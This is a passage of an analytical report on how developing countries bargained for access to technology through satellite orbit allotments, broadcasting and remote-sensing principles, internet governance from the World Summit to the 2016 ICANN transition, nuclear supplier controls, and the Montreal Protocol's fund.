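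According to *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002), delegates debated the Declaration at ITU conferences in the 1980s, but nobody took it seriously. Colombia repeated its claim at the ITU in 2015, and 17 states, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, again refused to recognise it.

### The guaranteed positions of 1988

Developing countries had more success with a request they could all support, that orbital positions be reserved for them until they were ready to use them. A 1977 ITU conference had already reserved positions and channels for television satellites in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia, and a 1983 conference did the same for the Americas. The 1977 plan gave most countries only five channels, and Satellite Today (2000), a trade publication, reported a general view that five channels aimed at a single country were too few to support a business. Foggia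 and Mendas, in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, put the number needed at ten, which matches the more generous plan that governments adopted in 2000. By then, digital compression had also multiplied what each channel could carry.

The larger contest was over satellites for telephone calls and data. The ITU held a conference in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988, to settle how states would share the orbit. The South wanted orbital positions planned in advance. The United States and other technology holders warned that a plan would waste positions on countries with no satellites and lock in the technology of the day.

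The 1988 compromise reserved for every ITU member one orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth, and a beam covering its own territory. The aim, according to the ITU's treaty text, was "to guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" to the orbit in the bands it covered. Few satellites then used those bands. In the crowded bands that operators already relied on, first come, first served survived with some changes to help newcomers, so the technology holders kept what they were using. The South gave up its demand to plan the crowded bands as well.

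The reserved right is legally strong. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board confirms that an allotment, the ITU's term for a reserved position, never expires (ITU, 2023). A state that uses its allotment as planned does not have to coordinate with anyone.

### How many states have used them

States have converted very few of their allotments into "assignments" by registering actual satellite networks there. According to an annual report to the ITU's governing council (ITU, 2023), as of 2 May 2023 states had converted nine of about 230 allotments in the lower of the two frequency ranges and 15 in the higher. There are more allotments than members because some large states and overseas territories have allotments of their own.

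Ten states had made these conversions: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Mexico and Romania were members of the G77 in 1988 but have since left, so no current member of the group appears on the list. France accounted for six of the nine conversions in the lower range, covering its mainland and five overseas territories from a single position. These records do not support the claim by Foggia and Mendas, who work for the satellite operator Eutelsat, that many countries had converted their allotments. Even ten may overstate actual use, since a network can be registered without a working satellite.

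Cost is the obvious reason. A communications satellite and its launch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few small countries have enough traffic to justify a satellite that serves only their own territory. Only 116 of the ITU's 193 members had filed for any satellite network by early 2024. The plan is also outdated, as its opponents predicted. It is based on ground antennas 5.5 metres wide in the lower frequency range and 2.7 metres in the higher one, while most modern users want small dishes.

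Developing countries with satellites have mostly used procedures that don't require them to convert their allotments. By May 2023 India had obtained 11 networks in the planned bands in this way, China 13, Brazil five and Laos two. An African regional organisation had four, which it files through Côte d'Ivoire. These states could also serve neighbouring countries, which a purely national allotment would not allow.

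Unused allotments also lost protection over time. When an operator proposed a new satellite that might interfere with one, the ITU notified the state that held the allotment. Under the rule of "implicit agreement", a state that did not reply in time counted as accepting the interference. The Radio Regulations Board found that most governments that failed to reply lacked the staff or expertise to do so. By May 2023 the rule had degraded more than 20 allotments in the higher range, ten of them African.

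Malawi's orbital position was among the worst affected by interference. The plan aims for a signal 21 decibels above the interference, or about 126 times as strong. At the worst point in Malawi, the calculated figure was minus 9 decibels, so the interference would be about eight times as strong as the signal. Malawi still had its guaranteed position, but a satellite built to the plan could hardly have used it.

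Governments repaired some of the damage at a conference in Dubai in late 2023. They tightened the rule on implicit agreement, gave 41 states new television positions, nearly all to replace degraded ones, and gave nine newer states their first allotments for telephone and data services. They also created a procedure for restoring degraded allotments, which two states had used by March 2025, according to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). A separate procedure from 2019, meant to give developing countries easier access to the planned bands, had received no requests.

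The 1988 plan has so far given the South a form of insurance. That insurance would become more valuable if a poor country could afford a satellite and found every other position taken, but few have come close to needing it.

### The 1982 vote on television from space

In the 1970s governments expected satellites to send television straight to household dishes, bypassing the national broadcasters that most of them controlled. The Soviet Union proposed a treaty in 1972 that would have required a state's prior consent for broadcasts into its territory. Many developing countries supported the idea, while the United States opposed it on the same principle of free flow that it defended at UNESCO.

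The UN's committee on outer space works by consensus, but after ten years it had not reached one on direct satellite television. In 1982 the majority took the question to a vote, and the General Assembly adopted a set of principles on 10 December by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions (UNOOSA, *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites*, 1982). *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen*, a German legal study, notes that the resolution passed against Western votes. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan all opposed it. Until then, the Assembly had adopted its main texts on space law by consensus.

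Under the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), a state planning a television service aimed at another country must notify that country, consult it if asked, and start the service only on the basis of "agreements and/or arrangements" that comply with ITU rules. The text does not use the phrase "prior consent", but the receiving state could in effect refuse the service by refusing to make any agreement.

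Besides lacking Western votes, the principles were weak because they were only recommendations and because they exempted overspill, the signal that unavoidably crosses a border when a satellite serves its home audience. Only the older, binding ITU rules apply to overspill. They require broadcasters to reduce radiation over other countries as far as practicable unless those countries have agreed to it. The 1977 television plan, with its national beams, gave the South more of what it wanted than the 1982 resolution did.

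Neither stopped cross-border television in the 1990s. New satellites covered whole regions. Foggia and Mendas cite Eutelsat 13E as a European service that drew large audiences in many countries. In Asia, STAR TV began broadcasting from Hong Kong in 1991 and reached viewers from the Middle East to China without asking each government first.

Governments that objected to foreign satellite television used their own powers to restrict it. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993, soon after Rupert Murdoch, who had just bought control of the broadcaster STAR, called satellite television a threat to totalitarian regimes. In 1994 STAR dropped BBC news from its service to China because Murdoch wanted access to the Chinese market. A small country could pass the same law, but a broadcaster would have little reason to change its programming for so few viewers.

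### Images of other countries' territory

The United States launched the first Landsat satellite in July 1972 and sold its images to anyone. A mining company could buy images of the Bolivian Andes as easily as Bolivia's government could, and usually had more geologists to study them. Argentina and Brazil led the demand for a rule requiring a state's prior consent both to take images of its territory and to pass them on. In 1974 France and the Soviet Union proposed a narrower rule, under which anyone could take images but would need the state's consent to release data on its natural resources.

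American officials objected that requiring consent was unworkable. One Landsat scene is 185 kilometres on each side and often includes parts of several countries, so a single refusal would have kept the others from getting pictures of their own territory. A strict rule would also have hurt poor states first, since they had no satellites and had to buy images.

The two sides settled on 3 December 1986, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 41/65 without a vote. The resolution set out fifteen principles on remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from space. The South dropped its demand for prior consent, and in return Principle XII gave each state access to images of its territory, as soon as they were produced, "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". States that operated satellites also agreed to consult states that asked and to share information about approaching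 natural disasters. The principles cover only natural resources, land use and the environment, so they do not apply to spy satellites.

Principle XII gives a state access to images of its territory on the same terms as other buyers and at a reasonable cost, which nobody defined. The state therefore has no right to see the images before a mining company does. Its right to analysed information, such as a map of likely ore deposits, covers only what is "available" and held by a state that operates satellites, which excludes most private studies.

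Operators have largely followed the rule against discrimination. France began selling images from its Spot satellites in 1986 under an open sales policy, and a 1992 American law requires licensed companies to supply governments with raw images of their own territory on reasonable terms. This law went further than the principles, which are not binding.

The record on cost is more mixed. In 1985 the US government handed Landsat sales to a private company, EOSAT, which charged more than $4,000 for a detailed scene. A country the size of Kenya needs about 30 scenes for full coverage, so one set would have cost over $120,000. After Congress returned the programme to the government, the price fell to about $600 a scene for Landsat 7, launched in 1999, or around $18,000 for the same country. In 2008 the United States made the whole archive free.

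The 1986 principles did little to make satellite images free. American officials stopped charging mainly because high prices had discouraged use and brought in only modest revenue. Brazil and China, which launched a joint satellite in 1999, added some competition, and Brazil began giving away its images in 2004. The European Union later did the same with images from its Sentinel satellites. A poor state can now get images of its own territory for free, but it still needs people and computers to interpret them, which the principles did not provide.

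Access to satellite images has also failed in some sensitive cases. In October 2001, during the bombing of Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of the country, which kept them from aid agencies and journalists. Since 1996, American law has barred companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. As a close ally, Israel thus got from Congress nearly the protection that Argentina and Brazil had sought and that the South had failed to get from the UN.

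The table lists the 1986 principles as concluded, even though they are not binding, because satellite operators accepted them and the United States put the main promise into law. Neither happened with the 1982 principles.

| Test | INTELSAT | 1988 allotment plan | 1986 imaging principles | 1982 broadcasting principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as non-binding principles | No: a majority vote, and no rules took effect |
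| Technology holders joined and stayed? | Yes, until privatisation in 2001 | Yes | Yes | No: most voted against |
| Measurable access for the South? | Yes: circuits at a uniform price and leased domestic capacity | Hardly any: reserved positions, almost all unused | Yes, though high prices limited it until the 2000s | No |
| Lasted ten years? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

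## Control of the internet, from the 2003 World Summit to the 2012 Dubai treaty

Every government had a seat at the ITU, a UN agency, when it divided up the satellite orbit, but the internet developed outside the UN. By 2003 ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, managed the internet's domain name system under a contract with the US government. Developing countries used the UN's World Summit to challenge that arrangement and to ask who would pay to bring their people online.

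### The naming system and who should run it

Every internet name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or Kenya's .ke. A computer looking up a .ke name relies on the root zone, a short file that lists every top-level domain and the servers responsible for each. If someone deleted .ke from the file, .ke names would stop working for most of the world within days.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has coordinated the domain name system since 1998. Until 2016, it checked each requested change to the root zone, the US Department of Commerce approved it, and the American company VeriSign edited the file. The United States is not known to have removed any country's domain, but other governments disliked depending on its restraint. In August 2005, a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, after American conservative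 groups complained. Brazil and other states also objected, but the United States was the only government whose approval was needed to add the domain.

Two models of governance competed. In intergovernmental governance, which the ITU follows, states negotiate and decide, usually with one vote each, and everyone else can at most advise. In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil-society groups and governments all help to make the rules, and governments have no automatic right to the final say. ICANN claimed to follow the multistakeholder model. Its board made decisions and a committee of governments advised it, but one government could still refuse a change.

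Supporters of the intergovernmental model pointed out that a small state has a vote at the UN, while multistakeholder meetings favour those who can afford to send experts, mostly Northern companies. Their opponents replied that engineers had built a network that worked, and that several governments demanding more control also censored their citizens. The press-freedom argument at UNESCO had been similar.

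### Geneva, Tunis and "enhanced cooperation"

The ITU organised the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Some campaigners revived the idea of a "right to communicate" from the UNESCO debates. Governments in Geneva could not agree on finance or internet governance (ITU 2006) and asked the UN secretary-general to set up a group on each.

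The working group on governance proposed four models in July 2005. One would have given the US role to a new council of governments linked to the UN, and another would have created no oversight body. The United States had already announced that it would keep its power to approve changes to the root zone. In September the European Union proposed giving governments a larger collective role, which left the United States without its usual allies. A committee under Masood Khan of Pakistan met seven times between 13 and 15 November (ITU), and negotiators settled the text on the eve of the summit.

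The resulting compromise forms part of WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). It never mentions ICANN, and in it governments agreed that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively". US oversight therefore continued. Developing countries obtained three things:

- A promise that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain, which addressed the fear of deletion.
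- An Internet Governance Forum, open to governments, companies and civil society, to discuss public policy. The Forum would have "no oversight function", could not make binding decisions and would not replace any existing body.
- A process of "enhanced cooperation" to let governments carry out their responsibilities "on an equal footing". It excluded day-to-day technical matters, and the secretary-general was to start it by the end of March 2006.

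The governments did not define enhanced cooperation or say which body would run it. One submission to a later UN working group, which UNCTAD published, argued that the phrase was deliberately vague so that both sides could pretend to have solved the problem. Two working groups tried to define the phrase, and the second ended in 2018 without agreed recommendations, which supports that reading. BTW Media, a trade publication, notes that no text identified where a government could go to show that it had been denied equality.

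The European Commission (2006) counted Tunis as a success, because the EU had wanted a forum and had wanted to limit governments' role to broad policy. The South had little leverage to get more. It could withhold its endorsement of ICANN, but the naming system worked without that endorsement. Southern countries could also have set up a rival root zone, but they would have risked cutting their own users off from part of the internet.

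### The Digital Solidarity Fund

At a preparatory meeting in February 2003, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed a fund to close the digital divide, the gap in access to computers and the internet. Burnand reported in *Poor countries push for more technology funding* that most developing countries wanted new money, while industrial countries argued for redirecting existing aid.

When the Geneva summit failed to agree on the fund, Wade and the leaders of Geneva, Lyon and the province of Turin created it themselves on the summit's final day. According to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*, Geneva, Lyon and Senegal put in about €1 million between them. In February 2005 Ghana and the EU worked out a text in which governments merely "welcome" the voluntary fund (ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* (2005)), and that wording went into the Tunis Agenda. Wade and President Olusegun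 Obasanjo of Nigeria appealed for contributions in Tunis, but few people came to hear them (Sandrasagra 2005).

The fund's regular income was supposed to come from public purchasing by governments that chose to take part. A participating city would put a clause in its computer contracts requiring the winning supplier to give 1 per cent of the price to the fund. In theory this came out of the supplier's profit, but a supplier could raise its bid to cover it, so the city risked paying more than one without the clause.

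Kapya and Jaston (2017), in *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*, estimate that the fund raised $6.4 million in almost four years, about half as much per year as UNESCO's small communication programme. Gifts and pledges announced by late 2005 already totalled about €5 million, or more than $6 million, so either many donors failed to pay or the 1 per cent clause brought in very little. France is the only Northern national government on the ITU's list of donors, with €300,000, and Senegal, Nigeria and Algeria each offered more.

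The fund's leaders then fell out. Its new president and Wade no longer believed in the clause and wanted to move the fund to Africa. In January 2009 its secretariat closed, and an assembly in Bamako asked for an audit that had apparently not begun by April, according to board member Daniel Pimienta. Geiger (2009) replied to Pimienta in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing*, blaming the choice of a private foundation in Geneva that paid Swiss salaries. High overheads certainly hurt, but even with low overheads the fund could have done little for the world's unconnected people on less than $2 million a year.

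### The Dubai conference of 2012

Governments that wanted more authority over the internet turned next to the ITU, where they could write binding rules. In December 2012, delegates from 151 countries met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that set general principles for international telephone services and the payments between operators.

Some proposals went far beyond telephones. Several governments wanted a say over internet names and addresses. Others backed a rule, first suggested by European operators, under which the sender of internet traffic would pay the network that delivered it. If a Kenyan watched a YouTube video, Google would owe the Kenyan network a fee. Such fees might have replaced some of the income poor countries were losing as callers moved online. Negotiators dropped both ideas. The remaining disputes concerned milder provisions,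 which appear in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013).

| Provision | Final wording | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Recognises states' "right of access" to international telecommunication services | Human rights belong to people, not states |
| Article 1, scope | Covers "authorized operating agencies" serving the public | Could extend to internet providers |
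| Article 6, security | States "shall endeavour" to keep networks secure | Could justify inspecting content |
| Article 7, spam | States "should endeavour" to limit unsolicited bulk messages | Identifying spam means judging content |
| Resolution 3, internet (non-binding) | Recalls that all governments should have an equal role, and invites members to discuss internet policy at the ITU | Brings the internet into the ITU's work |

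The right of access mattered to countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan. Delegates could not agree on it and decided by a vote, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012). The United States then announced that it would not sign. *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT* (Tamanikaiwaimaro, 2012) reproduces a press call in which Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, listed five objections, covering scope, spam, security, attempts to control names and addresses, and the internet resolution. Kramer said that any one of these would have been enough reason to refuse.

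The final text included some concessions on these points. Article 1 excludes "content-related aspects" from the treaty, and the resolution took its phrase on the equal role of governments from the Tunis Agenda, which the United States had accepted in 2005. The main change was the venue. In Tunis the phrase had led to a forum without powers, but the ITU can write treaties, and the majority in Dubai had just shown that it was willing to vote.

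The chairman counted 89 states that signed the Dubai treaty and 55 that did not (Khalil 2012). BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* described a bloc led by the United States against Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East. The official list of signatories (ITU) shows a more mixed division. Nearly 80 of the 89 belonged to the G77, including Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, but India, Kenya, Chile and Colombia did not sign. South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, all OECD members, did. Egypt and Qatar also signed, although LIRNEasia (2012) listed them among the states that had voiced doubts from the floor.

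Very little changed for the states that refused to sign the 2012 treaty. It took effect on 1 January 2015 but did not bind them, and they kept following the 1988 regulations, including in their dealings with signatories. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* (2012) predicted that two sets of rules would cause confusion, but operators had mostly moved to commercial contracts, which both treaties allowed. CircleID (2012) observed that the non-signatory countries still dominated internet traffic.

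Kramer played down the danger by wrongly claiming that the regulations were not legally binding. The ITU's constitution makes them binding on the states that accept them. The treaty was weak because its most disputed articles required states only to "endeavour", and because the states with most of the networks stayed out. In Dubai, members proposed revising the regulations periodically, perhaps every eight years. No conference has been held since to revise them, and two ITU expert groups have failed to agree on whether another revision is needed.

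### The end of US oversight

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance of the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and the main technical bodies called for faster moves to make ICANN's oversight global. Brazil, whose president the agency had spied on, hosted an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo the following April.

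The Commerce Department had announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's engineers, companies, user groups and government representatives spent two years writing a replacement. The new rules gave them the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors, and raised to 60 per cent the share of the board needed to reject unanimous advice from governments. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

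Developing countries thus got half of what they had asked for in 2003. Neither a single government nor a UN body now approves changes to the root zone. ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts and sanctions laws apply to it. The new arrangement was tested in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains after the invasion and ICANN refused.

The World Summit probably contributed to the US offer to give up its oversight role, since it made that role a standing diplomatic grievance. But the offer came more than eight years after Tunis, when revelations about its surveillance had embarrassed the United States and the dispute in Dubai had shown how many governments might back an ITU alternative. The concession weakened the case for more radical reform, as the loans that the International Monetary Fund offered before the 1964 trade conference had done.

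### The review of 2025

On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly concluded its twenty-year review of the Summit by adopting the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) by consensus. The document's main decision was to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, after earlier extensions of five and ten years. Governments only reaffirmed their Tunis agreement on enhanced cooperation.

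According to Global Partners Digital (2025), G77 members complained during the negotiations of a governance deficit, in which Northern governments and companies increasingly shaped decisions that affected developing countries. Negotiators also argued over whether to add a segment for governments to the Forum, and settled on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". The American technology industry association CCIA (2025) welcomed the text as a commitment to the multistakeholder model, while the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, read it as support for a multilateral approach.

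The question of financing went to another study group, a task force led by the ITU that is to work "within existing resources" and report in 2027, 24 years after Wade made his proposal. Internet use rose from just over 15 per cent of the world's population in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025. Most of the investment behind this growth came from private companies, with help from development banks and public funds, and little of it can be traced to the Summit. Only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 94 per cent in high-income countries.

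### Whether forums without powers matter

| Test | Internet Governance Forum | Digital Solidarity Fund | Dubai treaty | 2016 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded? | Yes | Yes, as a private foundation | Yes, among the states that accepted it | Yes |
| Technology holders joined and stayed? | Yes, though US support is now uncertain | No | No | Yes |
| Measurable access for the South? | No | Hardly any | No | No: it changed control, not access |
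| Lasted ten years? | Yes | No | Yes, without most technology holders | Yes |

One view is that the Forum has lasted because it cannot impose rules on anyone. The United States and its companies could attend without risking an unwelcome rule, whereas in Dubai they rejected even a mild treaty because a body with powers would apply it. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) credits the Summit with avoiding a treaty and top-down rules, and recommends that the UN's new AI dialogue build on the Forum.

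The Forum's harmlessness does not fully explain its survival. The Digital Solidarity Fund also threatened nobody, but it closed within four years because it needed money that Northern governments did not want to give. The Forum needed only a small secretariat and a yearly host, and each side preferred it to the other side's alternative. That support has limits. Three weeks after the Assembly made the Forum permanent, President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 listed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which houses the Forum's secretariat.

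The opposing claim that such forums change nothing is nearly true of the two original disputes. The Forum did not decide who controls the root zone, and it had no money to connect people to the internet. It also did not satisfy the governments that wanted more power, many of which asked for it in Dubai seven years later. Pielemeier and colleagues themselves acknowledge persistent criticism that the Summit's dialogue has produced few tangible results.

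The claim goes too far in one respect, because more than 170 national, regional and youth forums now follow the same model. They have given people in developing countries practice in debating internet policy, often with their own governments in the room. Some of that experience may have helped them take part in reforming ICANN, though nobody has measured the effect. But such practice is a poor substitute for the computers or cables that a government seeks. The forums could also make matters worse if they let technology holders answer every demand for a decision with an invitation to another meeting.

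## Trading access for restraint over nuclear technology, ozone and virus samples

The South had little that the technology holders needed in the disputes over the internet, but it had more in three other negotiations. Rich states wanted poorer ones to do without nuclear weapons, give up ozone-depleting chemicals and share samples of dangerous viruses. They offered technology, money or medicine in return.

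### The nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material.

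The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contains two main promises in return. Under Article VI, members must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help should consider the needs of developing areas.

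Southern countries could refuse to rule out building a bomb, but few were capable of building one, so most gave up little by promising not to. The promise mattered most when it came from the handful of countries with reactors, trained physicists and a hostile neighbour. Several of these, including India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil, refused to sign the treaty. Many weaker states had their own reason to join, since the treaty also bound their neighbours.

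### Supplier controls after India's test

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy".

The treaty let members sell nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA inspection, but its export rules did not cover know-how. France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty and could undercut anyone who applied it strictly. Kissinger's advisers offered him a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the quiet meeting. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014)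 lists the founding members of the resulting Nuclear Suppliers Group as Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, none of which was a developing country.

In the autumn of 1975, the seven supplier states approved guidelines asking exporters to show "restraint" in transferring sensitive technology, chiefly enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a weapon needs about 90, but the same kind of machine can produce both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb. Proposals to restrain frontier AI face a similar overlap between civil and dangerous uses.

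French officials worried that the group would look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that it would decide by consensus. As a result, the guidelines were voluntary and reflected what the least willing member would accept. The suppliers published them in 1978 but held no regular meetings until 1991, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. The meetings resumed after the Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how far Iraq, a treaty member, had got with a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the group added controls on goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

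The suppliers also began to insist on full-scope safeguards. Suppose a country outside the treaty buys one reactor from abroad and builds another itself. Under the older rule, inspectors could check only the imported reactor and its fuel, so the country could make plutonium in its own. Under full-scope safeguards, it must open both to inspectors before it can buy anything on the suppliers' main list, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains. This added no burden for treaty members, because they had already accepted inspection of everything. The restraint on enrichment and reprocessing did affect them, since a supplier could refuse a member that had kept all its promises.

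### Why the South called the controls a breach

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered for the movement's treaty members at the review conference in May, described peaceful cooperation as part of the "grand bargain" that made the treaty acceptable. The members also made the charge of gatekeeping, objecting to "non inclusive and targeted" export controls and to safety and security measures that serve as a pretext for denying technology to developing countries.

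The South's legal case rests on the conditions that the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets for exports. Article III requires inspection and adds that inspection must not hamper economic development. A supplier that refuses to sell an inspected enrichment plant to a member in good standing is therefore adding a condition that a small group wrote in private. The suppliers can reply that "the fullest possible exchange" does not oblige anyone to sell a particular machine, and that the right in Article IV depends on keeping the promise not to build weapons. Both readings fit the text. The South's reading better matches the bargain it was offered, while the suppliers' reading better accounts for the danger, because a member can legally build an enrichment plant, withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice, and then make weapons.

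The suppliers weakened their own case in 2008, when they exempted India from full-scope safeguards. India could import reactors and fuel without joining the treaty, while members that had given up weapons still faced restrictions on sensitive technology. In the 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement's treaty members complained of nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty. India belongs to the movement but not to the treaty, so it was not part of the statement.

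The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes that the suppliers' group has grown from seven members to 48 and that outsiders still call it a cartel or club. The group has responded in part by saying "participation" instead of "membership".

### What the treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil, which had once pursued rival nuclear programmes, joined later in the decade. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back. North Korea, which joined and then left, is the treaty's clearest failure.

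The supplier controls slowed some programmes without stopping them. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and backed out two years later under American pressure. Pakistan then made its bombs with enriched uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. George Vest, a State Department official who helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had written that its guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent countries from developing weapons on their own.

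The promise of access achieved much less. At the end of 2024, only five G77 countries in the treaty generated nuclear power: Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa already had working reactors when they joined. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme supports work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. It runs on roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions and is also open to countries outside the treaty. In 2026, the Non-Aligned members asked for larger and more predictable funding.

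*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the conference deadlocked over Iran, after regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found disagreement over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses. Members remain in the treaty despite these disputes, probably because most still gain from their neighbours' restraint.

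### The ozone holdouts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial states agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten extra years to comply and could raise their use to that level in the meantime. China and India stayed out. Neither had done much to cause ozone depletion, and both expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator.

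The South had bargaining power because its CFC use could have grown enough, as more of its people bought refrigerators, to cancel out the industrial countries' cuts. China and India had about 2 billion people in 1990, and at 0.3 kilograms each they would have used 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. Industrial countries accounted for roughly 85 per cent of the little over 1 million tonnes used worldwide in 1986, so their planned cut would have saved fewer than 500,000 tonnes.

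China and India said at a London conference in March 1989 that they needed help with the costs. The United States at first opposed a new fund, then reversed its position in June 1990, days before governments met again in London. There they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund. It started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments also agreed, at American insistence, that the fund would set no precedent for other environmental problems.

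The deal linked the two sides' obligations. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, had argued that poor countries should not have to meet deadlines if the money and technology did not arrive. Under the amended Article 5, a developing country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the other members, who cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the case. Article IV of the nuclear treaty gives a member no such remedy.

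### How the Multilateral Fund worked

A committee of 14 governments, seven donors and seven recipients, runs the fund. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither group can control the money alone. In practice, the committee has decided by consensus.

The fund pays the incremental cost, meaning the extra expense of switching from CFCs. For example, a hypothetical refrigerator factory that uses 150 tonnes of CFCs a year might need $1.5 million for new equipment and an extra $300,000 for replacement chemicals over the period the fund covers. The total of $1.8 million works out to $12 per kilogram of annual CFC use eliminated. In 1995 the committee set a ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram for household refrigeration, so the project would qualify. The committee refused to pay for converting factories built after July 1995,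 which removed the incentive to build a factory in order to be paid to convert it.

Such sums were possible because substitutes existed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. A ban therefore threatened the chemical companies less than it first seemed to.

Donors also stood to gain far more than they paid. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the protocol's long-run benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, against costs of $21 billion. If the United States had cut its use alone, the costs would have been the same but the benefits only about $1.4 trillion. By these estimates, other countries' participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, whose share of the fund's first budget was about $60 million. The benefit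 figures depend heavily on the value the agency placed on each life saved, but even if they were a hundred times too high, other countries' participation would have been worth about $22 billion.

By the mid-2020s donors had contributed more than $4 billion to the fund, and they agreed to provide $965 million for 2024 to 2026. In an average year, the fund has received about as much as UNESCO's communication programme spent in 40 years.

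Industrial countries ended most CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the world has eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances that the protocol controls. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

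The Montreal Protocol bans trade in CFCs with countries outside it and restricts trade in products that contain them, so a country that hoped to export refrigerators had a reason to join even without money from the protocol's fund. These restrictions may explain why small countries joined, but China and India had large home markets and negotiated until the fund existed.

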